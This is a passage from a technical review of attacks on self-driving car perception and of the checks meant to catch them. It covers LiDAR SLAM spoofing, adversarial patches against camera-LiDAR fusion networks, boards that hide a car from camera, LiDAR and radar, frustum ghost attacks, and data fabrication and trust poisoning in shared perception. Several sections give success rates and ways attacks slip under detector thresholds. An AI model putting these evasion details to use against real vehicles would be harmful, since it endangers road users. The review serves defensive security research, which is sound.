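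LD3 needs visible lane lines. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal in places without them, because an attacker can't choose when the take-over effect occurs. LD3 would probably also have detected the 3-metre shift in the traffic-light attack, if there were lane lines before the junction. But lane lines look much the same for long stretches, so LD3 can't detect a false position that is in the correct lane but 50 metres short of the junction. That error could remove a stop sign from the list of signs the car expects.

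### Moving walls in the LiDAR data

LiDAR-based position estimates can also be attacked. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) targeted simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map while estimating the sensor's position within it. SLAM software aligns each scan with earlier ones to infer how far the sensor has moved. Buildings and corners normally make the alignment reliable, so earlier attacks worked mainly in open places with few such features.

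D-SLAMSpoof adds a false wall that moves between scans. Software that assumes a static scene attributes some of the wall's motion to the car. The wall moves little enough from one scan to the next to pass the software's outlier test. In simulations using recorded drives, with attacks from 100 roadside positions on each of three routes, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of attacks on average across three SLAM programs, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall.

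In an indoor test with real laser equipment, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. The team ran each program 100 times on each recording, so these were not 100 separate physical attacks. The sensor was again the VLP-16, and the team expects newer LiDARs with randomised pulses to resist the attack. They did not test matching against a stored HD map.

Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the motion inferred from LiDAR with the motion measured by inertial sensors and wheels. It calculates

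D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂,

where E₁ is the disagreement in direction, E₂ is the disagreement in speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR estimate and navigates by the other sensors until the attack ends. It then restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

In simulation, 96% of ISD-SLAM's alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the attack-induced errors. The team acknowledges that good weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. They report no test against an attacker who knows the defence. A false wall that caused only a slow drift might stay within the inertial sensors' normal error. The temporary switch suits the team's threat model, in which the car soon passes a single roadside device, but not one in which the attacker follows the car.

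### When the map is wrong

A map can contradict the camera without any attack. Road crews move lanes, put up temporary signs and replace traffic lights, and surveyors make mistakes. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues rebuilt their traffic-light system to rely less on the map. The new version ignores a mapped light that the camera doesn't detect. If the camera detects an unmapped light in two consecutive frames, the system adds it.

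A system that trusts its camera over its map handles roadworks well, but it can't use the map as a security check. It treats a real light as a mapping error if an attack hides it from the camera, and it accepts a false light as new if an attack creates one for two frames. Apollo stops when it can't find a mapped light, which is safer against hidden lights, but the car would also stop for a light that a road crew removed last week.

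Wu and colleagues don't measure how often maps are wrong, although the rate matters a great deal. If 1% of mapped signs were out of date and attackers had altered one sign in a million, a car that passes 200 signs a day would meet two mapping errors daily, and only about one conflict in 10,000 would come from an attack. Reports from other cars could help distinguish roadworks, which affect every passing car, from satellite spoofing, which may affect only one. They wouldn't help distinguish roadworks from stickers, because every car passes those too.

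Connected cars also depend on shared map updates. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists HD maps among the data these cars receive from the cloud, so a corrupted update could give a whole fleet the same false map data.

An outdated map can also make spoofing easier. When a street no longer resembles its stored scan, the LiDAR matcher's position estimate becomes less certain, and the fusion filter gives more weight to satellite positions. Roadworks could therefore create the conditions for the take-over effect and also make disagreements between the map and the camera look routine.

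## Comparing cameras, LiDAR and other viewpoints

A camera and a LiDAR on the same car measure the same scene at almost the same moment, whereas a map may be out of date. A disagreement between the two sensors therefore has fewer innocent explanations than a disagreement with a map. To detect such a disagreement, software has to match the pixels and laser points that come from the same object.

### From a laser point to a pixel

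A cross-sensor check has five steps:

1. Calibrate. Engineers measure the LiDAR's position and orientation relative to the camera and express them as a rotation R and a shift t. A point p in LiDAR coordinates is then at Rp + t in camera coordinates.
2. Align in time. The two sensors rarely take their readings at the same instant, so the software moves each laser point to where it should have been when the camera took its picture.
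3. Project. The pinhole formula that placed mapped traffic lights in the image also works for laser points.
4. Match. The software projects the corners of each LiDAR box, draws a rectangle around them and looks for a camera box that covers much the same area. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
5. Compare. The class, size and depth of a matched pair should agree within a tolerance. An unmatched object is also a conflict if the other sensor has a clear view of it.

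Suppose the LiDAR is 0.5 metres above the camera and 0.3 metres behind it, and both point straight ahead. It measures a point 20.3 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the right and 0.9 metres below itself. Relative to the camera, the point is 20 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the right and 0.4 metres down. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at (960, 540), it should appear at

u = 1,000 × 1.5/20 + 960 = 1,035
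v = 1,000 × 0.4/20 + 540 = 560.

If the camera's software has drawn a box labelled "pedestrian" around that pixel, there should be a person about 20 metres away.

The tolerance has to cover several kinds of error. A half-degree mistake in the calibrated angle moves the projected point by about 9 pixels at any distance. A 5-centimetre mistake in the LiDAR's position moves it by 2.5 pixels at 20 metres, but by 10 pixels at 5 metres. If the readings are 50 milliseconds apart, a car crossing at 10 metres per second adds another 25 pixels of error at 20 metres. At that distance, these errors add up to about 36 pixels, or 0.7 metres, and an attacker could hide a shift of that size. Correcting for the object's motion removes most of the timing error and allows a much tighter tolerance.

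### Pictures without depth

A flat picture of a person is the simplest case for this check because its pixels match a real person's but its depth doesn't. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a child 1.2 metres tall stands 10 metres ahead. The child's feet appear 150 pixels below the horizon and the top of the head 30 pixels below it. The LiDAR measures both points as about 10 metres away.

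A picture projected onto the road would have to cover the same pixels. Its top edge would be 1,000 × 1.5/30 = 50 metres ahead, so the picture would be 40 metres long, and any laser echoes would come from the road surface. A picture only 5 metres long would look like a figure half a metre tall. On a flat road, no projection can imitate an adult whose head is higher than the camera, because the line of sight from the camera to the head never meets the road.

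Pictures on upright surfaces are harder to tell from real objects. A life-size poster of a person on the back of a lorry has a plausible size and distance. The remaining clue is that the laser points inside the person's outline lie on the same plane as the points around it, whereas a real person stands out from the background. A cardboard cut-out also stands out, so this check misses it, but it is a real obstacle and the car should avoid it anyway.

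A wall painted to look like open road causes the opposite conflict, in which the camera detects no obstacle and the LiDAR measures a solid surface. A car that always used its LiDAR over its camera when they disagreed would handle both the wall and the projected child correctly, but it would also drive into any obstacle whose points a laser attack had removed.

### Why fusion is not a check

Many current systems never make this comparison. They feed both sensors into one network, which combines features, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute from each input. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified example to explain how an attack on one sensor spreads. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of image features and LiDAR features, with no check that the two sensors agree. If an attack changes an image feature with weight w by Δ, the fused feature changes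 by wΔ, whatever the LiDAR measured. With w = 0.4 and Δ = 5, it changes by 2.

One team attacked six camera-LiDAR networks using printed patterns that affect only the camera. Across the six networks, a patch on the target object reduced average confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156, while the detection of other objects hardly changed. The attack worked even though the camera contributes little to these networks' accuracy. DeepInteraction, for example, has a mean average precision of 0.692 with LiDAR alone and 0.699 with both sensors, but the patch reduced its confidence in the target from 0.658 to 0.110. A camera-only network's confidence fell somewhat further, from 0.955 to 0.095.

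The effects of patches on the road varied more between networks. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one network and from 0.886 to 0.553 in another, as these two networks missed nearby objects that the patch didn't touch. The other four networks were almost unaffected. The fusion design therefore matters a great deal, although none of the six designs protected an object that carried a patch.

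For a physical test, the team photographed people with and without a printed patch and inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames. Average confidence fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which other people stood in similar positions, so the experiment did not test a complete car.

Fusion still offers some protection. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that fused networks usually withstood attacks on one sensor better than networks that used that sensor alone. But training a fused network to resist attacks on one sensor often made it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. It could also hurt performance on normal data. The early-fusion network's precision on such data fell from 0.361 to 0.200 after training on attacks that altered the whole image. Training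 on attacks against both sensors avoided some of these problems but added little robustness.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested Transfuser, a network that steers a simulated car using cameras and LiDAR. On one route, simulated blur on every camera image reduced its score from 100 out of 100 to 0.13 and led to 11 collisions, although the LiDAR data stayed correct. With some of the other attacks, stronger interference sometimes did less harm, so the individual scores are not precise measures of danger.

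In all these tests, the LiDAR still measured the object that the network missed. A separate check could have flagged a person-sized cluster of points on the road with no detection around it. It would need the raw points or the output of a second detector that uses only LiDAR, because the fused network's output does not show which sensor supported it.

### Comparing two outputs from one image

A system with only one camera can still compare the outputs of different networks. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared object detection, which draws boxes, with instance segmentation, which marks the exact pixels of each object. Two results match if their boxes have a sufficient IoU, such as 50%, and their labels are the same. If the detector finds N₁ objects, the segmentation network finds N₂ and M of them match, the consistency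 score is the harmonic mean of M/N₁ and M/N₂, which simplifies to

C = 2M/(N₁ + N₂).

If one set has 10 objects, the other has 8, and 7 match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector output 30 objects instead of 10, and 3 match, C falls to 6/38, or 0.16. The system raises an alarm when C is below a threshold.

The team tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving images, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best pair.

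The best pairs were networks with similar designs, even though an attack on one usually damaged the other too. In one such pair, an attack on the detector cut the segmentation network's precision from 19.8 to 1.5 out of 100. But the two networks detected different numbers of nonexistent objects and labeled them differently. Similar networks also agreed more often on clean images, which made disagreement under attack easier to notice.

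An adaptive attack targeted both networks and was designed to make their outputs agree. For the pair the team examined, the average score was 0.91 on clean images, at most 0.10 when the attack targeted one network, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack. Even with the strongest emphasis on agreement that the team reports, the AUC was 0.95.

But these attacks disrupted objects throughout the image. Because the score is averaged over the whole image, it is poorly suited to detecting an attack on one object in a busy street. Suppose each network finds 20 objects and 18 match, so that C = 0.90. If an attack hides one matched pedestrian from the detector alone, C falls to 34/39, or 0.87. If it hides the pedestrian from both networks, C is 0.89. Chen and colleagues do, however, report detecting a physical patch that caused errors on traffic signs.

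The two networks also share a camera, so comparing their outputs can expose an attack on a network but not a scene that misleads the camera. For example, a good photograph of a person placed in the scene produces a box and a mask that agree perfectly, but both are wrong about the depth.

### Comparing overlapping cameras

A second camera lets the system estimate distance from geometry. If two cameras are B metres apart, an object at distance Z appears at positions that differ by fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.5, the difference is 50 pixels at 10 metres and 25 at 20 metres. A pair of cameras can therefore detect that a painted road is a flat wall, provided the paint has enough detail to match between the images. The estimate becomes less accurate with distance. At 50 metres the difference is only 10 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the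 estimated distance by about 5 metres.

Sahu and colleagues instead train a detector, AD², to learn from examples what normal combinations of images look like. It receives images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. One part of its network relates the three views, and another relates the two moments. AD² then labels the current images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or small digital changes that create ghost objects.

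AD² correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from a simulated route that was not in its training data. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample and had about a twentieth as many parameters as CyberDet, an earlier detector that was 98.1% accurate.

The perfect score is limited evidence because AD² had trained on the same three attacks and no attacker tried to evade it. A simple measure of image sharpness also detected every blurred sample, so some of these attacks can be recognised without comparing cameras. AD² may have learned to recognise features such as coloured strips, rather than to check whether one physical scene explains all three images. Showing that it makes this check would require new attacks that make each image look ordinary but leave the views inconsistent.

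### How many sensors can be wrong

Comparing two sensors' outputs can show that they conflict, but not which sensor is wrong. Cheng and colleagues raise this problem for alarms that compare camera and LiDAR outputs, because the car still has to decide which output to use.

A system can tolerate more wrong sensors when more of its sensors distinguish one possible scene from another. Let d be the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between any two scenes the car needs to tell apart. An attacker has to falsify at least d sensors to make one scene look exactly like another, so the system can detect any attack on fewer than d.

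Identifying the true scene is harder. If q sensors are wrong, the true scene conflicts with at most q readings, while every other scene conflicts with at least d − q. The true scene is certain to fit best only if q < d − q, which means 2q < d.

| Sensors that distinguish the scenes (d) | Wrong sensors the system can always detect | Wrong sensors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
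| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The earlier majority vote over three copies of a label is the case d = 3. For control systems, *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) derives the largest number of attacked components that still allows a correct estimate of the system's state. It also proves that if a controller can keep a system stable despite attacks on its sensors, an estimator can recover the state despite them, so a controller can't avoid the estimation problem by working without the true state.

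The value of d depends on which signs the system must tell apart, not on how many sensors the car carries. A camera, a LiDAR and a map can all help to distinguish a stop sign at a junction from a rectangular speed limit sign, so d is 3 and the system can correct an error in one of them. Only the camera helps to distinguish a circular 30 sign from a circular 80 sign on a road where either is plausible, so d is 1, and adding a radar or a second LiDAR doesn't change that.

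These limits also assume that the correct sensors are accurate within the tolerance, have a clear view of the object and are calibrated correctly. Fog can use up the allowance for wrong sensors even without an attack. With d = 3, the system can correct only one wrong sensor, so it can't correct the errors if fog blinds a camera and an attacker spoofs the LiDAR. The number q counts sensors rather than attackers. One poster can mislead three cameras at once, so three cameras don't provide a useful majority against posters.

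### Other vehicles as extra viewpoints

In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles share their viewpoints by exchanging point clouds, neural network features or detected bounding boxes by radio. This helps each car detect objects that are blocked from its own view, but it also lets a compromised vehicle send false data. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) explains that digital signatures verify that a message came from an enrolled device, but not that its content is true.

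Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied an attacker who controls one participating vehicle. The attacker can calculate what a LiDAR would have measured if a ghost car were present, including the correct occlusion, so the false point cloud can pass the single-scan checks described earlier. But it can't change what the other vehicles measure. The team's defence, CAD, uses that fact:

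1. Each vehicle divides the area around it into free, occupied and unknown regions. Areas behind objects are unknown, as are areas too far away to measure well.
2. The vehicles exchange these maps and adjust them for the motion of objects, because their scans happen at slightly different times.
3. Each vehicle looks for regions that one map marks as free and another as occupied.
4. It merges the maps, giving priority to its own, and compares the result with the detected objects. A detected car should not stand in free space, and every occupied region on the road should have a box.

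The paper's headline result is that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%. Its detailed results for simulated traffic are lower, with a defence success rate of 81% to 84% against the targeted attacks and a true positive rate of only about 40% when the attack removes an object instead of adding one. CAD also needs at least one uncompromised vehicle with a view of the region. If no such vehicle can see behind a parked lorry, an attacker can add a fake car there without conflicting with another vehicle's observations.

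CAD ignores small conflicts, since maps from different vehicles never match perfectly. A later study puts CAD's threshold at about 2.7 square metres. A ghost car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers 8.1 square metres, well above the threshold. Shifting a real car of that size sideways by half a metre creates a conflict of 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 square metres, which is below the threshold.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested shifts of this kind. The attack shifted the apparent position of a neighbouring car slightly in successive frames, so that the car seemed to be changing lanes. In simulated driving, this caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. Shifting an approaching car away from its true path increased the risk of a collision in 40%. The attacker knew the perception network but not the software that tracks objects and plans the route.

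CAD and the other published defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. Some of these defences average differences over a feature map with about 140,000 locations. The attack changes only about 50 of them, so it barely affects the average, just as a single missing pedestrian barely affects an image-wide consistency score. The team's own defence instead examines the area around each safety-critical object. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 5%.

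### When uncompromised vehicles disagree

More sensitive checks also give attackers a way to discredit uncompromised vehicles. Many defences lower their trust in a vehicle whose data conflicts with the majority. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that exploits this rule with a physical object that looks like a vehicle to a LiDAR from most directions but not from directly behind. The car behind the object reports no vehicle while the others report one, so the defence lowers its trust in the car behind.

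The strongest effect was on MATE, a defence that updates its trust in each vehicle over ten frames. It flagged the targeted car in 87.8% of simulated scenarios, compared with 12.9% when an ordinary vehicle stood in the same place. In recorded real traffic, the rates were 55.2% and 27.8%. Overall detection accuracy fell by at most 6.0 percentage points. The largest drop came in a test where the defence's trust in the targeted car hardly changed, so the odd object itself probably caused much of the loss. Tests with full-size prototypes and a real LiDAR reproduced the difference between the rear and side views, but all the vehicles were stationary.

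TrustFlip doesn't violate any physical constraint. One real object explains all the readings, even though laser pulses pass through part of it from one direction but hit a solid surface from another. The defences enforce a stronger rule, that uncompromised vehicles will detect the same objects from any position, and this rule is false for some shapes. The sensor-counting argument fails for the same reason. The targeted car appears to be wrong even though its sensors are working correctly.

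Defences that resisted TrustFlip tended to do so because they were insensitive to single objects. ROBOSAC, for example, compares the complete set of detections from each group of vehicles, so one disputed object rarely affects its decision. This also makes it weak against small shifts in one car's position. A defence that examines individual objects closely may be easier to turn against an uncompromised vehicle.

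Liu and colleagues propose a partial remedy called TrustReflect. Each vehicle first runs the defence on its own data and marks suspicious regions as uncertain, and the others ignore those regions when they update their trust. This reduced the 87.8% rate for MATE to 28.6%, and a 50.8% rate for CAD to 0.5%. A compromised vehicle could also avoid losing trust by marking its own false data as uncertain, but the other vehicles would then exclude that data, so it couldn't create a ghost object.

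## Attacks that deceive several sensors consistently

An attacker who wants every sensor to agree on a false scene has the least to falsify if that scene differs from the true one in only a few readings. Putting a real object in the road may not require falsifying any readings, because the sensors measure the object accurately and the software misinterprets the results.

Researchers have studied these possibilities much less than attacks on single sensors. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies and found only seven that attack sensor fusion. They cite three as manipulating one sensor, as the printed patches of Cheng and colleagues do, and four as acting on several sensors at once. Only a minority of the 48 studies tested attacks in real weather and lighting, and none examined an attack that degrades perception gradually. A gradual attack on calibration could be especially harmful because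 every comparison between sensors depends on calibration.

### Accurate readings, wrong interpretation

Let hᵢ(s) be the reading that sensor i should give in scene s. The readings r₁, …, rₙ pass an ideal consistency check if a single scene s gives hᵢ(s) ≈ rᵢ for every sensor. When working sensors measure a real scene, that scene meets the condition, so the readings pass even if the network detects the wrong objects in them.

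Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, exploited this gap with slightly misshapen objects. The attacker leaves a misshapen traffic cone, bench or toy car in the road, hoping that an automated car will fail to detect it and hit it. The camera and LiDAR both measure the object's true shape, but the networks that process their data don't detect the object. The attacker needs full knowledge of the networks and recordings of the road.

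The team tested two LiDAR networks from different versions of Apollo, each paired with Apollo's camera network or with YOLOv3, a camera network included in Autoware. They inserted the objects digitally into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it. The success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench, and between 91% and 97% for the toy car. A toy car designed against one pair of networks also succeeded against the other pairs about 75% of the time.

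The attack moved points on the cone's surface by only about 3.4 centimetres on average. With movement limited to half a centimetre in each direction, the cone still fooled both networks 76% of the time, while random dents of about 3.4 centimetres worked only 8% of the time. The 105 people surveyed generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as a normal one, so the need to look ordinary hardly constrains this attack.

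The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, the team drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR around an altered cube 75 centimetres wide. An Apollo LiDAR network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube, but this test didn't include a camera. The team tested both sensors on a model road, with a cone at about one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at only one. In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 kilometres per hour hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone every time. Nobody tested a full-size object on a moving car with both sensors running. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that such attacks carry over from simulation to the real world, but only for LiDAR.

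Comparing the readings with the network's output can reveal this error, although comparing them with each other can't. The separate check suggested earlier for fused networks, which looks for clusters of LiDAR points with no detection around them, would apply here too. A scanner with beams 0.2 degrees apart would collect about 400 points from a cone 1 metre tall and half a metre wide, and software doesn't need to recognise the cone to tell that something solid is there. Spray, exhaust fumes and tall grass would cause false alarms, and the check would miss debris too flat to stand out from the road.

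Cao and colleagues instead tested ways to make the networks more robust. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the adversarial cone's success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect, though an attack adapted to the smoothing would probably do better. Retraining YOLOv3 on altered objects reduced the bench's success rate from 100% to 69%. The team also suggests adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions.

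### A generated figure that two detectors miss

*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows much less and sees only the detectors' output boxes and confidence scores. A language model uses this output to revise a computer-generated figure of a person until the detectors miss it.

The team tested the method on 50 moments from ten nuScenes scenes, with the figure 5 to 15 metres ahead and turned in four directions. One detector, YOLOv10x, used only the camera, and the other, MambaFusion, combined camera and LiDAR data. All the tests were digital. The table gives the share of trials in which each detector missed the figure.

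| Figure | Missed by camera detector | Missed by fusion detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated figure | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Random revisions | 14.1% | 35% | 13.9% |
| Designed against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20.3% |
| Designed against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 13.7% |
| Designed against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

A figure designed against one detector usually failed to fool the other, so adding a second detector of a different kind protects against an attacker who ignores it. An attacker who targets both can overcome much of this protection. Requiring the figure to look like a person also limits the attack somewhat, since both detectors missed it 64% of the time with this requirement and 80% without it.

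The figures also worked against detectors that the team had not used to design them. When the team substituted a different camera detector, both detectors missed the figure 54% of the time. With a different fusion detector, the rate was 66%. On KITTI, which was recorded with different sensors, it was 59%.

These rates probably overstate the danger on a real road. The team designed a separate figure for each moment and then measured its success from the same four directions, but a real attacker has to choose a figure before the car arrives. Each design also took 800 queries, so an attacker would need a copy of the perception system to experiment on.

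The definition of a miss also favours the attacker. A detection counts only if its label is right and its box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 metres wide, shifting it sideways by 0.2 metres reduces the IoU to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The figure would therefore count as missed, although a car would still brake for the shifted box. This may partly explain why the fusion detector missed 20% of the ordinary figures.

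The paper's comparison with earlier attacks is unreliable. It reports that the method of Cao and colleagues fooled the camera detector 18.6% of the time but fooled both detectors 20.9% of the time, which is impossible.

Li and colleagues did not test a surface check, but it should work here too, because the figure's LiDAR points remain in the data when the detectors miss the figure.

### One object that affects three sensors

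Radar can defeat an attack designed for cameras and LiDAR. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier method that hides a car by placing an object on its roof. In 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the camera network detected the car 1% of the time and the LiDAR network 51% of the time, but the radar detected it every time. A system that accepted a detection from any sensor therefore never missed the car.

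Zhu and colleagues then designed small flat boards that affect all three sensors. The boards mislead the camera network by their appearance and the LiDAR network by their positions. They also deflect part of the radar signal, so the car's echo falls below the detection threshold. The boards transmit nothing, and the readings all come from one real scene, a car with boards near it. But neither a weak radar echo nor a missing LiDAR echo proves that the road is empty.

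The attacker in this study knows the whole perception system and chooses the road and the target car in advance. The team drove a real test car with all three sensors towards the target, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. Without the attacker's boards, each sensor's software detected the target in at least 97% of frames. When drones carried two boards with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre, all three missed the target in 90% of 351 frames. Boards disguised as an advertisement and a roof sign on the target car worked about as well.

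The attack became less effective at close range. The system never detected the target beyond 15 metres, but detected it in 5% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and in 24% between 5 and 10. These detections may come too late for the car to stop, and tracking software may dismiss them as false alarms because they are scattered. When the team fed the perception results into Apollo's planning software, the car collided with the target in both test scenes. Without the attack, it stopped 8 metres away.

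In simulation, the team also designed boards against six other fusion systems and reduced their detection rates from 100% to 10% or less. Most of these systems depended mainly on one sensor. By the team's measure, LiDAR accounted for 81% of the influence on the output of BEVFusion, a camera-LiDAR network, and radar accounted for 99% in RRPN, a camera-radar system. An attacker has less to manipulate in such a system than in one that relies equally on all its sensors. Weighted Box Fusion, which combines the bounding boxes from separate detectors, depended about equally on all three sensors.

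Retraining helped only partly. When the team trained the perception system to be less sensitive to objects in the positions that such attacks use, the attacks' success rate on KITTI fell from 94% to 50%.

A surface check might do better, because boards close to a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would cover only about a tenth of its rear, and the LiDAR would still measure most of the rest. PhyScout's motion test could also help if the system had detected the car before the attack began. Zhu and colleagues tested neither check.

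### Distances that a camera cannot measure

A camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 20 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right appears 75 pixels from the image centre, and so does a point 30 metres ahead and 2.25 metres to the right. The box around a car in the image therefore limits the car's position only to a frustum, the kind of wedge that CARLO examines. False LiDAR points anywhere in that frustum fall inside the box when software projects them onto the image.

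*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu et al., 2021) calls an attack that uses this freedom a *frustum attack*. The paper assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the perception software and can't affect the camera, but who can inject up to 200 LiDAR points and knows roughly where a real vehicle is.

Fusion protected well against simpler spoofing. When the team placed false points without regard to the camera image, three of four fusion networks generally detected a ghost less than 5% of the time. EPNet was the exception, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

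Placing the false points in line with a real vehicle removed most of this protection. In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 points, and the team added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it. The fusion network detected a car at the false position and none at the true one, so the camera's evidence for the real car in effect supported the false detection.

The team simulated over 75 million frustum attacks on KITTI data, using three LiDAR networks and four fusion networks. Nearly every vehicle between 15 and 40 metres away was vulnerable in all seven networks, meaning that at least one tested combination of distance and number of points created a ghost. This result doesn't measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and an attacker who can't see the system's output won't know which combination works. Hiding the real vehicle was harder. At 35 metres, some combination worked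 for about half of the vehicles in every network except EPNet.

Most ghosts placed behind real vehicles also passed the occlusion checks. At least 92% got past CARLO, because the real vehicle blocks most of the rays that would otherwise cross the ghost's box. Shadow-Catcher missed 58% to 91% of the ghosts when paired with PointPillars or one of the four fusion networks, and it wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects. The team reconstructed Shadow-Catcher themselves and used boxes from the detectors, which are less accurate than the hand-labelled boxes in the original tests.

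The ghosts can also move plausibly, as the team showed in three tests of one scene each. In the first, a simulated attack at a junction, the team injected ten successive clusters of points over two seconds. Eight produced detections that passed the tracker's outlier test, and the resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second, a one-second attack on a motorway made the car in front appear to accelerate away, which could cause the following car to speed up. In the third, the team altered recorded sensor data from a simulator, and Apollo braked hard.

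The team also injected points into a real VLP-16 LiDAR and moved them smoothly towards and away from a target car. The laser and the LiDAR were both stationary, so this didn't show that an attacker could keep the laser aimed at a moving car. Spoofing equipment has since improved. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks based on emerging hardware, includes fusion detectors.

A size check would limit how far an attacker can shift a car's apparent position. A car 1.8 metres wide spans 72 pixels at 25 metres. If cars are between 1.6 and 2.1 metres wide, one that spans 72 pixels must be between 22 and 29 metres away. The check would reject the false position 7 metres behind the car but accept one 3 metres behind.

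A second camera would narrow the range further. With cameras half a metre apart, an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance of a car 25 metres away by only about 1.3 metres. LIFE, an earlier defence, uses stereo cameras, but Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it compares too few points to expose a small false cluster, though they did not test it. A surface check would have more points to detect in the example above, because the real car's 238 points no longer have a box around them.

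### False signals that agree

An attacker who falsifies both the camera and the LiDAR data doesn't need a real vehicle in the right place. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes creating a ghost object by projecting an infrared image for the camera and injecting matching LiDAR points. The attacker doesn't know the network's parameters, but can estimate the relative positions of the two sensors and must have both in line of sight.

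Khan and Hasan tested the idea only digitally. They added a matching image and point cluster 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car in 400 KITTI scenes. The network detected 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

But the test provides little evidence about fusion. The detector was PointPillars, which ordinarily uses only LiDAR data. Khan and Hasan describe it as part of an early-fusion system, but they don't report a comparison test with only the LiDAR data falsified. In 2020, Sun and colleagues fooled PointPillars more than 80% of the time with LiDAR points alone, although their ghosts were much closer to the car. The false images may therefore have contributed little to the 85.5%.

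The attack would also be much harder to carry out physically than by editing the data. The LiDAR used for KITTI takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, and both false signals have to arrive within the same fusion cycle. Bright sunlight can drown out the infrared image. The attacker's estimate of the calibration has to be accurate, because a half-degree error shifts the image by about 9 pixels relative to the LiDAR points. A person half a metre wide spans 17 pixels at 30 metres, so the IoU between the image and the projected points would be only about 0.3.

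The car's motion makes a projection on the road even harder to maintain. The earlier picture of a child 1.2 metres tall stretches from 10 to 50 metres ahead of the car. After the car moves 5 metres, a real child would appear 240 pixels tall, but the unchanged picture would appear 267 pixels tall. The attacker would have to keep correcting the picture as the car approached, while moving the LiDAR points to match.

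A second camera would expose the picture even before the car moved, because the top of the picture is 50 metres away, whereas a real child's head would be 10 metres away. Projecting a separate picture for each camera wouldn't help the attacker, because both cameras would record both pictures.

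## Acting on a failed check and measuring the protection

A check that detects a false scene protects people only once the car acts on the result. The car must usually act within a second or so, often without knowing which reading is wrong. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most research on attacks against automated vehicles treats detection separately from control and offers only a few predefined responses.

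### What a car can do about a conflict

The most drastic response is to drop the object, as CARLO does when too many laser rays pass through the object's bounding box. This removes a fake object, but it removes a real pedestrian if the check is wrong. A milder response is to restrict the possible labels. The road-sign gate keeps the sign and discards only the labels that its shape rules out. A car can also stop using one sensor for a while, as ISD-SLAM does with a spoofed LiDAR, but only if it can identify the unreliable sensor.

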